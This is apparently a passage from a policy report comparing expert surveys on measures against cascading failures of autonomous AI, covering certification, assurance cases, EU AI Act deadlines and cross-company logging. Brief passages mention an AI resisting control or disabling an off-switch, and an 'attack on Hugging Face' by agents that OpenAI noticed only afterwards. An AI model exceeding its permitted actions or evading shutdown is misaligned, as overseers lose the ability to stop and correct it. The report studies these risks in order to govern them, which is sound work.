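Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure was required by law, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. The ratings therefore compare the measures' potential, but they leave out the main objections to some measures, such as missing test standards for audits or auditors who aren't independent. Suppose that good audits would prevent half of all failures but only a third of audits are good, while drills would prevent a quarter and nearly every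 company can run them properly. Audits would then prevent about 17% of failures and drills almost 25%, even though audits have twice the potential.

Incident reporting benefits from the same assumption. Waymo at first withheld the number of its stalled cars, and OpenAI failed to act on warning signs that it could have reported. Even a legal duty to report may leave gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty is uncertain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

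Agreement also reflects how confident experts are that a measure would help, not how much they expect it to help. If 91% of experts believe that reporting would help a little and 63% believe that information security would help a great deal, security could still be the better investment. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreement is not a vote for adopting a measure, because the survey left out costs and side effects. Their finding that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible needs similar caution, because it counts everyone who did not tick "not feasible", including people who answered "I don't know".

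Only eight respondents specialised in critical infrastructure. Each respondent makes up 1.3% of the sample, so readers can convert the published percentages for the choice of ten back into numbers of people.

| Measure among the ten | Infrastructure specialists (8) | Everyone else (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced information security | 7 | 24 |
| Outside audit before release | 6 | 43 |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 5 | 37 |
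| Risk assessment before release | 4 | 36 |
| Whistleblower protection | 3 | 38 |
| Safety drills | 0 | 12 |

Information security was the specialists' most frequent choice, though only about a third of the others picked it. Eight specialists are too few for a firm conclusion, and with 27 measures, one or two such differences could arise by chance. But the difference is large, and it comes from the group that knows these sectors best. Information security protects a developer's models and secrets from theft, which would make attacks on infrastructure harder but would not stop an accidental failure from spreading. It is harder to explain why none of the specialists chose drills, unless they too were thinking of all four risks.

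AI safety specialists, who made up 29 of the 76 respondents, favoured incident reporting more than the rest did. Twenty of them put it among their ten measures, compared with 22 of the other 47. Those 47 chose audits (27), whistleblower protection (26) and assessments before release (25) more often. Only three of the 13 specialists in democratic processes chose incident reporting. These choices cover all four risks, so they do not contradict the 91% for critical sectors, but they suggest that the overall support for reporting depends partly on who replied.

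Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. Uuk and colleagues suspect that the survey therefore missed practical knowledge about what companies can carry out. More industry replies might have lowered the scores of measures that are costly or difficult in practice, but also of measures that companies simply dislike, so it is unclear whether the ranking would have been more accurate.

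The survey is also two years old. It covered models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and respondents had not yet seen a case like the Hugging Face attack. Some might now rate restrictions on autonomy and tool use higher, or give more weight to safeguards during testing. Nobody appears to have asked experts to rate the same list of measures since.

### What the list left out

A list of 27 measures is necessarily selective. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) later collected 831 from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. Many of these probably overlap, and the paper sorts them without testing or ranking them, but their number shows how much a result can depend on which measures are listed.

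The survey directly covers only one of the six families of national measures, incident reporting. Outside audits resemble certification, but they examine one AI model before its release, while certifying an autonomous system would also have to cover its other software, equipment and surroundings. Access for researchers and disclosure to regulators serve some aims of auditability, but no item required companies to keep records that would let an outsider reconstruct a failure. The item closest to a shutdown rule would make companies prepare to halt a model as soon as it crossed a set limit. It does not cover backups for the services that depend on the model, and without them the halt could itself start a cascade. The survey does not cover liability or public education.

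The measures the experts rated can be narrower than their names suggest. Release in stages scored only 59%, but here it meant gradual access to a new AI model, starting with few users and uses. The score is therefore not evidence against sending out software updates in stages, which would have limited the CrowdStrike failure to a small fraction of the machines.

When Uuk and colleagues invited further suggestions, several respondents named measures from the missing families. They proposed fining rule-breakers and making vendors pay for damage. Some wanted penalties after systemic failures, such as disruption of financial markets by AI. Others suggested emergency plans that assign roles in advance, monitoring of models in use, and a transparency index to help users understand a model's risks. Nobody rated these suggestions, so their absence from the ranking doesn't show that experts consider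 them less effective.

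## What do other expert panels put first, and why do their rankings differ?

Five other expert panels put off-switches, resilience or well-funded regulators first, and most of their lists omit incident reporting. The panels judged measures for AI, software or infrastructure between 2019 and 2024. None directly ranked national measures against cascading failures of autonomous systems, so that ranking has to be inferred from their answers to other questions.

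All five studies used the Delphi method or a variation of it. In a Delphi study, experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. This lets them consider objections they had overlooked, which a single questionnaire doesn't allow. The method does not make a panel more representative, though, and some of these studies followed it loosely.

### Panels on linked systems and infrastructure

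In the panel closest to this subject, Weir, Dyson and colleagues (2024) asked 12 futurists, technology executives and other specialists what might go wrong by 2040 as software systems owned by different organisations interact. Their report, *Interlinked Computing in 2040*, includes a warning from the chief technology officer of a large software company that cascading failures become much more likely once several organisations are involved. The cause also becomes harder to find, because separate organisations share less information. Five of the seven experts with an opinion agreed with a related forecast that it will be harder to tell accidents from crimes.

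The experts suggested remedies in interviews, and the researchers counted how many agreed with each:

- AI safety laws, together with safety rules for what governments buy, had the support of 11 out of 12.
- All 11 who had an opinion wanted more social science expertise applied to these problems.
- All 10 who had an opinion wanted degree courses that combine technical skills with law.
- Five out of seven supported systems that check their own safety and results as they run.

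These counts are not a ranking. Among those with an opinion, a larger share supported the degree courses (100%) than the laws (92%), but the laws had one more supporter. The laws were also a response to fears about AI in general, mainly that competition would lead developers to cut corners on safety. Two experts thought an AI accident killing a million people by 2040 was plausible, though others disagreed. Sceptics of legislation expected large technology companies to shape the rules in their own favour and doubted that one country's law would have much effect on a global market.

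A later study from the same university, Lancaster, dealt with infrastructure directly. For *The Human Factor*, Weir, Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 specialists, 17 of them based in the UK, about software risks to the country's critical infrastructure up to 2040. Of the 20 who gave a view on cascading problems, 18 agreed that growing interconnection would sometimes let minor faults escalate and affect vital functions, 12 of them strongly. Some of the others said that designers can isolate systems from one another, or that operators are already making them more resilient.

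The panel's greatest worry was a poor response to accidents and attacks, rather than cascades. Such a response could result from lack of training, unreliable data, organisations that withhold important information, or an unprepared government. The researchers had expected AI to dominate, and nearly everyone discussed it, but the panel's only main concern about AI was its use in phishing and similar deception.

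The interviews produced 15 possible remedies. Each expert then picked five in order of priority, and the researchers kept the eight with the most support:

- resilience of whole systems
- secure design from the start
- better risk management
- training for professionals
- research into how people and technical systems interact
- simulated attacks on systems and their staff
- legislation, regulation and government support for resilience
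- education of end users

At a workshop afterwards, four of the experts and three government specialists focused on resilience and legislation to support it. Resilience here means planning for incidents, duplicating vital parts, using a variety of systems, and designing each one to lose its functions gradually instead of all at once. The argument for it assumes that some attacks and failures will get through. It fits the 2025 Amazon outage well, since most of the disruption came after the original repair. One expert pointed out that duplicate parts cost money, which is also why the panel wanted government involved. Private companies own much of the infrastructure and have less incentive to prevent a disaster than the people who would suffer from it.

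Workshop participants supported legislation, but mostly in general terms. When they split into three groups to match remedies with risks, no two groups linked legislation to the same risk. Weir and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of legislation, which could help with almost any of the risks. One participant thought legislation was only a way of getting other remedies carried out, not a remedy in itself. The panel did identify one specific legal gap, the lack of any equivalent of product liability (a manufacturer's duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product) for software supplied as a service.

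The infrastructure experts included end-user education in their final eight, but they defined it narrowly as teaching users to recognise AI-enhanced phishing and to understand how digital systems change their jobs. They did not consider it a substitute for good design.

### Off-switches for a future general AI

The largest of the five panels considered artificial general intelligence, which did not yet exist and was defined as an AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at least about as well as a person. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the study, in which participants could return as often as they liked over six weeks in late 2023 to read others' comments and edit their own. People from 65 countries signed in, and 229 gave at least one answer.

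The organisers listed 41 requirements for governing such systems outside the military. Many were duties for a proposed United Nations agency that would certify each country's licensing procedures. Participants scored each requirement out of 10, and the published percentages show the share of scores that were 9 or 10. The requirements closest to the six families of national measures scored as follows.

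| Requirement | Scored 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| The AI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| People and automatic systems can turn the AI off when it breaks operating rules | 70% |
| The developer proves that automatic shutdown works | 65% |
| The developer proves safety before the UN agency certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Built-in audit software pauses the AI after an unexpected or undesired action | 55% |
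| Authorised third parties carry out unannounced inspections | 47% |
| National liability laws are clear | 40% |
| Countries have licensing procedures | 39% |
| AIs from different countries and companies follow agreed protocols when they interact | 39% |
| Users keep a log from which others can reconstruct a decision | 33% |
| Embedded software audits the AI continuously and reports to national systems | 29% |

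The protected off-switch scored highest of the 41 requirements. The protocols, which address interconnection most directly, came far behind. One participant expected rules for how such AIs interact to be hard to put into law.

Even the off-switch had critics, who warned that turning off a general AI could be destructive and that someone might trigger the switch by mistake or use it as an attack. One participant suggested switching off separate modules instead of the whole system. Supporters of logs compared them to an aircraft's flight recorder, which made the causes of crashes easier to find, while opponents feared for users' privacy or asked who would receive the data. Participants who objected to continuous audits doubted that any organisation would judge impartially, and expected people who ignore the law to bypass the software. Companies might resist inspections of their training data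 for fear of losing trade secrets or exposing security weaknesses.

In one comment, a participant made a case for liability that the 40% figure does not reflect. The participant thought that governments would be able to prevent very little in advance, so laws on liability and accountability would have to exist and be enforced, but feared that legislators knew too little about the technology to write them well.

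The panel's enthusiasm for off-switches makes sense given the danger it had in mind, an AI that might resist control. In most of the incidents since 2010, operators could stop the system, but stopping it didn't undo the harm, as with Waymo's stalled cars. The panel's scenario has seemed more plausible since the attack on Hugging Face, though an off-switch would have helped there only after OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

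The Millennium Project counted 2,109 numerical and written answers, about nine per respondent. It doesn't report how many people scored each requirement, so a small gap, such as the one between liability (40%) and licensing (39%), can't be treated as meaningful.

### Two European panels and the place of regulation

Two European panels seem to contradict each other. One ranked funding for regulators first, while the other rated regulation below every other type of measure.

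In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 researchers, policymakers, campaigners and industry experts in spring 2024, as the European Union was completing its AI Act. They used a Policy Delphi, a form of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreements rather than seek consensus. They did not ask the panel to revise its first answers, and only 12 of the 29 took part in both rounds.

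In the second round, the experts rated how important six features are to keeping EU regulation effective as AI changes. Enough resources for enforcement came first, with 84% calling them important and 67% very important. Several experts pointed to the EU's data protection law, which they thought the European Commission had enforced too weakly. One wrote, "We need very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise." Updating the rules came second at 78%. A definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies and the Act's risk-based approach each received 61%, and standards developed with industry received 55%. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under a regulator's supervision, came last at 50%.

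In the same panel, 80% disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry to regulate itself through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. This does not show that they opposed certification, because someone who wanted compulsory certification by an independent body would also have disagreed.

In the first round, the experts each picked the three most important gaps in EU regulation from a list of ten. Only two of the 22 respondents chose unclear liability for harm from general-purpose AI, while twelve chose the concentration of power in the largest US companies. But respondents could consider a gap important without putting it in their top three, and Ojanen and colleagues report that they still saw a law on AI liability as an important addition.

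The other European panel took part in SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020. In the first, experts answered open questions, and the remedies they proposed most often were regulation (13 mentions) and education campaigns (11). In the second, about 20 experts rated each of 52 measures from 1 to 5 on how desirable, how feasible and how likely to happen it was. A measure's overall score was the average of its three ratings.

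| Type of measure | Desirable | Feasible | Likely | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory (18 measures) | 3.70 | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
| Technical (8) | 4.34 | 3.56 | 3.29 | 3.73 |
| Other (26) | 4.12 | 3.85 | 3.49 | 3.82 |

Education campaigns ranked third of the 52, with a score of 4.19, behind investigative journalism and the exchange of best practices. Supporters argued that campaigns would make the public aware of both the opportunities and the threats. No regulatory measure reached the top 15, nor did certification or third-party testing and audits.

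In the last round, the experts chose the three of those 15 they considered most important for immediate action. The most votes went to methods for testing AI systems thoroughly, guidelines and toolkits for developers, and dialogue with the people affected. Those who chose the guidelines wanted to put abstract ethical principles into practice and keep organisations from developing incompatible approaches. Hardly anyone justified a choice by the harm it would prevent. This limits what the panel can add on cascades, as does its main focus on problems such as privacy and discrimination.

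The low score for regulation partly reflects doubt that governments would act. Regulatory measures scored 0.42 points below the "other" group on desirability but 0.70 below it on likelihood. The panel's most wanted regulatory measure, better enforcement of existing human rights law, dropped out of the leading group because it seemed less feasible. Both European panels wanted governments to enforce the law better, so they agree more on this point than their headline results suggest. SHERPA's own team disagreed with its panel and recommended a stronger EU regulatory framework and a new EU agency for AI.

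### The five panels compared

In the table, "not asked" means the panel did not vote on any comparable measure. The experts in the first two panels proposed the options themselves, so a measure may be missing because few of them thought of it.

| | Futurists (12) | Infrastructure experts (22) | General AI panel (229) | EU policy panel (29) | AI ethics panel (about 20 per measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
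| Risk asked about | Problems from linked systems by 2040 | Major incidents in UK infrastructure by 2040 | Loss of control or misuse of a future general AI | EU rules that fail to keep up with AI | Harm to ethics and human rights |
| Measures on offer | 4, from the experts | 15, from the experts | 41, from the organisers | Several short lists, from the researchers | 52, from the experts and the project |
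| Top choices | AI safety laws and purchasing rules; social science expertise | Resilience; legislation to support it | Protected off-switch | Resources for enforcement | Testing methods; guidelines; dialogue |
| Certification | Not asked | Not in the final 8 | 39% for licensing, 57% for proof of safety | Only as part of self-regulation, which 80% rejected | Not in the final 15 |
| Auditability | 5 of 7 for self-checking systems | Not in the final 8 | 29% to 55%, depending on the method | Not asked separately | External audits not in the final 15 |
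| Incident reporting | Not asked | Not in the final 8 | Not asked | Not asked | Not in the final 15 |
| Liability | Not asked | Not in the final 8, but raised as a legal gap | 40% | 9% chose it as a top-three gap | Not in the final 15 |
| Public education | Only degree courses, 10 of 10 | In the final 8, for end users | Not asked | Not asked | 3rd of 52, but not in the final top 3 |
| Shutdown and backup | Not asked | Backup in the final 8, as part of resilience | 65% to 75% for off-switches | Not asked | Not in the final 15 |

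The largest apparent disagreement is over incident reporting. It came first in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, but, as its row in the table shows, three of the five panels here never voted on it, and it did not reach the final list of the other two. Their rankings are therefore only weak evidence against the survey result, and they don't confirm it either. The infrastructure experts came closest to the idea when they named poor information sharing as a reason organisations respond badly.

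Averaging the panels' rankings would produce a misleading order. Only one panel rated public education as a campaign for the general public, and that panel ranked it high, so an average over the panels that asked about it would put it near the top. Auditability would rank much lower, largely because one panel disliked the particular methods presented to it.

### Why the answers differ

Even within one panel, small changes in wording can greatly affect a measure's ranking. In the general AI study, 39% of participants gave top scores to national licensing, but 57% did so for a requirement that developers prove safety before certification. Both are forms of certification, but the safety requirement specifies what developers must show, while licensing is described only as a procedure, which could be strict or lax. Figures for auditability ranged from 29% for continuous checks through embedded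 software to 55% for software that also pauses a misbehaving AI. The pause, which is effectively a shutdown rule, may explain the difference.

The scoring method also affects the rankings. The Millennium Project counted only scores of 9 and 10, which favours measures that a few people strongly support over those that everyone moderately supports. If five people score one measure 10, 10, 4, 4 and 4, and another measure 8 each, the first gets 40% and the second gets 0%, although their averages are 6.4 and 8. We therefore can't tell from the 40% for liability laws whether the other 60% opposed them or would have given them an 8. A scale that counts anyone who agrees, as in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, could produce a much higher figure from the same opinions.

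Forcing experts to rank options can produce an order even when they hardly prefer one option to another. In the first round of the EU policy study, 21 experts ranked five priorities from 1 to 5. Transparency and fairness came first with an average rank of 2.81, and citizen participation came last with 3.14. If everyone had ranked at random, each priority would have averaged about 3. Respondents complained that they considered many options equally important, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions from the second round. They also discarded the results of a rating question that some respondents had mistaken for a ranking.

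The studies treated enforcement very differently. Uuk and colleagues had respondents assume good enforcement, whereas the EU study included it as an option, and it ranked first. The ethics panel had to judge how likely each measure was, which raised the overall rank of some measures it did not much want. Ethical codes of conduct ranked 22nd of the 26 "other" measures for desirability but fifth overall, because they are easy to adopt. In the general AI study, participants brought up enforcement themselves. Some asked why a UN agency should succeed with AI when the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

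A measure that experts rate highly only when they assume good enforcement is of little use without a budget and a competent authority. The high ratings for audits and incident reporting depend on this assumption, and the EU panel's first choice suggests that many experts doubt such an authority will be in place. Resilience depends less on a regulator during a failure, since an operator with a working backup can use it without waiting for permission, although someone still has to make sure that the backup exists.

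The panels also had different stages of a failure in mind. The infrastructure experts assumed that some failures would happen and asked how to limit the damage, which leads naturally to backups, training and recovery plans. Testing and proof of safety apply before a system goes into use. The off-switch applies when a system is misbehaving but someone can still stop it. A country could sensibly adopt all of these measures, so an expert who puts resilience first doesn't necessarily disagree with one who puts testing first.

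It is harder to judge how much the rankings depend on who answered. The EU panel had only two industry respondents in its first round and one in its second, and Ojanen and colleagues accept that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. The infrastructure panel grew largely through referrals from colleagues and other participants, which can bring in people who think alike, though the researchers used many separate contacts to reduce this problem. The general AI panel was the most international, but it deliberately included diplomats, lawyers and ethicists as well as technical experts, and 76% of those who gave their gender were men.

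The panels had different members and answered different questions, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from each. A better test would give several groups of experts the same list of measures, covering all six families, and describe a specific cascade, such as a cloud outage that disables hospital systems. Half of each group could rank the measures assuming a capable regulator, and the other half assuming the regulator their country actually has.

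## Can certification of single systems prevent failures of the whole?

Certifying systems one at a time can make initial failures less common and limit some of their spread. It cannot rule out a failure of the whole, because much of that risk comes from how systems interact and what they share. Its value also depends on what developers must prove to be certified. The experts on the general AI panel rated proof of safety well above licensing procedures.

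### How certification works

Certification starts from a standard, a written requirement such as "the robot stops before it touches a person". The developer gathers evidence, such as test results and design documents, that its system meets the standard. An assessor checks the evidence and grants the certificate, perhaps with conditions, or refuses it. The assessor may be a government agency, an outside company or, under some laws, the developer itself. The certificate covers the design that the assessor examined, so a significant change calls for a new check.

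For conventional machines, much of this consists of following tables. Engineers rate how dangerous a function's failure would be, and the standard prescribes matching safety measures. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why this approach suits machine learning poorly. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. Machine-learning models for common classification tasks generally err between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times, so even the best of them err ten times too often. Some newer models may do better, and a machine can compare several sensors before it acts. But the developer then has to explain why that combination is safe enough, which a fixed table does not allow for.

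Adler and Klaes therefore propose assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also sets out the assumptions on which the argument depends. A much simplified case for a robotaxi might read:

- **Claim:** The car is safe enough to cross junctions in this city when the traffic lights have lost power.
- **Argument:** It recognises a dark signal, treats the junction as a four-way stop, and asks a remote employee when it is unsure.
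- **Evidence:** Test drives, simulations, and records of how quickly remote staff answered.
- **Assumption:** A remote employee is free to answer within ten seconds.

A safety case that assumes remote staff can help a car when it requests help could be sound for one car but fail for a fleet. In a blackout, hundreds of cars may request help at once, much as Waymo's did in December 2025, and the assumption no longer holds. An assessor who reads the safety case can ask how many cars the staff can serve at once, but the car would pass a checklist that covered only whether it could call for help.

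The method still depends on someone anticipating the blackout. Adler and Klaes acknowledge that engineers can hardly foresee every situation in an open environment, and a developer may leave out an assumption it doesn't realize it has made.

### What certification can achieve

Certification's simplest benefit is keeping weak systems out of use. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) recommend compulsory safety evaluations for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, with stricter tests for a driverless limousine than for a children's toy. Developers would have to state where their system is designed to operate, and a government could forbid its use elsewhere. Reducing the number of initial failures reduces the total, as long as R (the average number of further failures each failure causes) does not rise.

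Certification also gives buyers and insurers a common measure of safety. A hospital that wants a delivery robot cannot test every model itself, and an insurer cannot easily price a risk that nobody has measured. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of US workshops, lists unavailable or unaffordable insurance among the consequences of poor safety assurance.

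A standard can also require systems to behave safely when a connection fails. For example, UK rules require a drone to be able to return safely to the ground if it loses communication or a system fails, according to Perlo and colleagues. Such a rule can lower R as well as the number of first failures. If R were 0.8, preventing a quarter of onward failures would cut it to 0.6 and halve the total number of failures.

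Behaviour that is safe for one machine may be dangerous when many machines do it at once. A single drone that lands after losing its signal causes little trouble, but if a phone network fails over a city, hundreds may come down together and try to land on the same open ground. A standard for behaviour after a lost connection should therefore include a test in which every unit in the area loses its connection at the same time.

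Topcu and colleagues say certification is complicated and costly even for airliners and nuclear plants, where people can tightly control the surroundings and handle exceptions. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to evaluate AI-driven robots.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Systems that are safe alone can fail together, which is the main objection to certifying them one at a time. An assessor who examined each program separately could have approved the programs behind the 2010 stock market crash and the 2025 Amazon outage.

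Shared components cause a different problem because they can make many operators fail at once. Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail that day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten rely on one certified component that has the same 1% failure rate and stops all of them when it fails, the chance is about 1%, or three to four days a year on average.

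| Arrangement | Average operator failures a day | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent components | 0.1 | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One shared component | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two components, five operators on each | 0.1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| One shared component, ten times as reliable | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When operators share a component, the average number of failures stays the same and trouble-free days become more common. But each failure stops every operator, leaving customers with no alternative.

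Certification can still be worthwhile here. Suppose it makes the shared component ten times as reliable, as in the last row. All ten operators then fail together about once in three years, far more often than with ten independent components, but the total number of operator failures falls to a tenth. On these figures, the certified shared component does less harm on average unless losing all ten operators at once is more than 100 times as bad as losing one, which is probably not true of food-delivery services but could be true of ambulance dispatchers.

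A figure like 10⁻²⁰ is unrealistic in practice because operators share weather, electricity and phone networks, and often suppliers they have never heard of. Topcu and colleagues point out that autonomous systems inherit flaws from open-source software and from a deep supply chain that their developers cannot control. If only one in a hundred of each operator's failures came from a hidden part that all ten shared, they would all fail together about once in 27 years.

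Certification may increase dependence on one supplier. Topcu and colleagues warn that an onerous process can shut out smaller companies with good technology, and buyers will tend to choose whichever component already has a certificate. To lighten the burden, the EU now lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form of quality management previously reserved for the very smallest. This may keep more suppliers in the market, but it also reduces scrutiny of their methods.

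### Certifying the connections

Defenders of certification can reply that assessors can look beyond single systems by certifying interfaces, testing systems together, and reviewing how many operators rely on one supplier.

An interface certificate would cover what one system may expect of another. Adler and Klaes describe a modular approach in which each supplier guarantees something about its component, provided certain assumptions hold. The manufacturer then checks that another component's guarantee supports each assumption. Their example is a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. If it relies on an infrared camera, its guarantee depends on the worker's body heat being detectable through clothing. No other component can guarantee that, so the assumption may become a restriction on what workers wear.

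The guarantees need to cover how a system behaves when it receives invalid responses as well as valid ones. An interface standard could have required Amazon to test how its customer support site handled both invalid responses and no response from the account database.

This works best when one manufacturer puts the components together, as in the factory robots that Adler and Klaes discuss. Between separate companies, nobody has the job of matching one firm's assumptions with another's guarantees unless a regulator or an industry body takes it on. Matching them would not have prevented the 2010 crash either, because the programs sent valid orders to the exchange and the danger came from their combined effect on the price.

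Only a joint test, in simulation or in a controlled trial, could reveal a failure caused by interactions between systems, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If each system changes once a month and must then be retested with the other nine, assessors would have to run 90 pair tests a month. These tests would still miss failures that occur only when three systems, or several hundred copies of one, interact. A regulator would do better to choose a few severe situations, such as a citywide blackout or the loss of a large cloud provider, and test many systems together under each.

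The science behind such tests is immature. In 2020, Topcu and colleagues were still calling for investment in ways to combine guarantees for separate modules into a guarantee for the whole system. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues found few reliable safety benchmarks for any kind of physical AI system and called for research on groups of these systems with different goals.

Reviewing dependence on suppliers is easier, because it mostly means counting how many operators rely on each one. An assessor who sees one application at a time will approve all ten operators in the example, since each has sensibly chosen a certified component. An authority that requires every applicant to name its critical suppliers, and their suppliers, can see that all ten depend on the same supplier. It could then require some of them to use a different supplier or keep a manual fallback.

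A second supplier has drawbacks too. In the table, splitting the operators between two equally reliable components cuts the chance of total failure from 1% to 0.01%, but raises the chance that at least five operators fail from 1% to 2%. The second component may also be less reliable than the first, or contain the same open-source library. The case for diversity is therefore strongest where losing every operator at once would be disastrous but losing half would be tolerable.

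### What the rules require so far

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in critical infrastructure. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties.

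| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone system for critical infrastructure | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, including many robots | Depends on machinery law | By 2 August 2028, under machinery law |

The first row matters most for cascades, but its check is weak. Among stand-alone systems, the Act currently sends only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, to outside assessors. A company that sells AI for running a power grid will assess its own product, and it has little reason to consider what would happen if every grid operator bought that product. Under *Article 43*, the European Commission can extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment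 prevents or reduces the risks.

Older designs may go uncertified for years, because a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the start date can keep selling the same design without certification until it changes that design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A widely used older component, which may be the one that most operators share, could therefore be among the last to be assessed.

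The Act's coverage of infrastructure also depends on what counts as a "safety component". The European Union now excludes AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger people or property. A program that only optimises electricity use might seem exempt, but its failure could contribute to a hospital losing power. The definition does not settle how indirect the link between the failure and the danger can be.

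The Omnibus moved the AI requirements for machinery into machinery law, and the Commission must write them in time for August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a machine maker will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The machinery law already prohibits machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, but it does not cover driverless cars or aerial drones.

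Perlo and colleagues describe a patchwork of other rules for vehicles and robots as of 2025:

- UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles.
- The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, to answer for a car in self-driving mode.
- AV STEP, a proposed US programme, would require approved manufacturers to disclose how they developed their vehicles and oversee them in operation.
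- ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers service robots.
- The standards body ISO announced plans in May 2025 for a standard on humanoid robots.

Most of these concern the safety or security of a single machine or fleet. As Perlo and colleagues describe them, none deals with a supplier that many fleets depend on.

Work on AI agents has made less progress. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that outside assessors can apply to cover, but puts it in a residual category for emerging technologies and sets no standard for it. Those assessors would not normally review an agent that helps run a water network, because its provider can assess it instead. The Australian report by Reid and colleagues can inform a standard, but an assessor could not certify a system against it.

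### Systems that change after approval

A certificate can go out of date within days. If a developer updates its software every week and an assessment takes three months, the assessed version will be about a dozen updates behind when the certificate arrives. Making every update wait for approval would also be dangerous, because some updates fix security holes that attackers already know about.

The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, the European Commission's text exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. This is practical for foreseeable changes, such as a robot adjusting its route as it learns the layout of a warehouse. It is less reassuring for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, because a provider can plan how a system will learn without knowing what it will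 learn.

The size of an update is also a poor guide to its danger, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. It may be better to certify how a company makes changes, for example by requiring it to test each update, send it to a small share of machines first, and be able to reverse it quickly. Governments have begun to look at updates directly. Perlo and colleagues report that Chinese officials announced rules for over-the-air updates to driverless cars, because such updates can contain bugs or conceal defects.

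A system's safety can also change without any change to its own software. For example, an operator's certified AI agent may run on another company's model and behave differently when that company replaces the model. Topcu and colleagues therefore recommend provisional approval, followed by continual checks that the original assumptions still hold. Modular assurance cases would make these checks easier, because they record which systems rely on a guarantee that has changed.

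Growth is another such change, because a remote team that can support 100 robotaxis may be overwhelmed by 800, even if every car runs the approved software. Topcu and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which developers should not deploy a system widely without assurance, but nobody can complete the assurance until the system is widely used. A regulator could approve a fleet in steps, say 100 cars and then 300, and require a new blackout test before each increase.

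## What must be recorded so that a failure across systems can be traced?

Certification cannot anticipate every way systems will interact, so investigators must also be able to work out afterwards what went wrong. When a failure involves several companies, investigators need records they can match across those companies. Each company has to log what task its agent was working on, when it did so, what it received and passed on, whose authority it acted under, and which other agent it dealt with. The EU's AI Act and the newest US state laws require only parts of this.

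Auditability requires both records and outside access to them. It differs from an audit of safety practices, which checks whether a company follows the safety rules that apply to it. A company could pass such an audit without being able to show what its agents did on a given day. A company that keeps perfect logs but lets no outsider read them is not auditable either.

### Three companies, three logs

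Suppose that on a hot afternoon a grid company's agent, A, needs to reduce electricity use. It asks agent B, at an energy broker, to cut 20 megawatts for half an hour but spare essential sites. B passes the task to agent C, at a building-services company, which switches off the cooling at 60 sites. One is a data centre whose servers overheat, and a hospital that depends on them loses its appointment system.

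| Company | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Grid company (A) | 17:00:10. Request 812 to broker: cut 20 MW. Accepted. |
| Broker (B) | 17:00:12. Job 4471 to contractor. Accepted. |
| Building services (C) | 16:58:40. Ticket 90: cooling off at 60 sites. Completed. |

Each log shows that an agent did its job, but nobody can tell from any one of them why the data centre lost its cooling. An opinion article in Observer describes the same problem in a chain of healthcare agents, where each party has a record that "proves its own innocence". Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Each company can log its own agents, but records from different companies stay separate unless the companies build a way to link them.

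A shared task identifier would connect the entries. A could create one number for the job, which B and C would copy into their logs and pass on with the task. Here the three companies gave the job three different numbers, so if the broker handled hundreds of jobs that afternoon, an investigator would have to guess which entries belong together.

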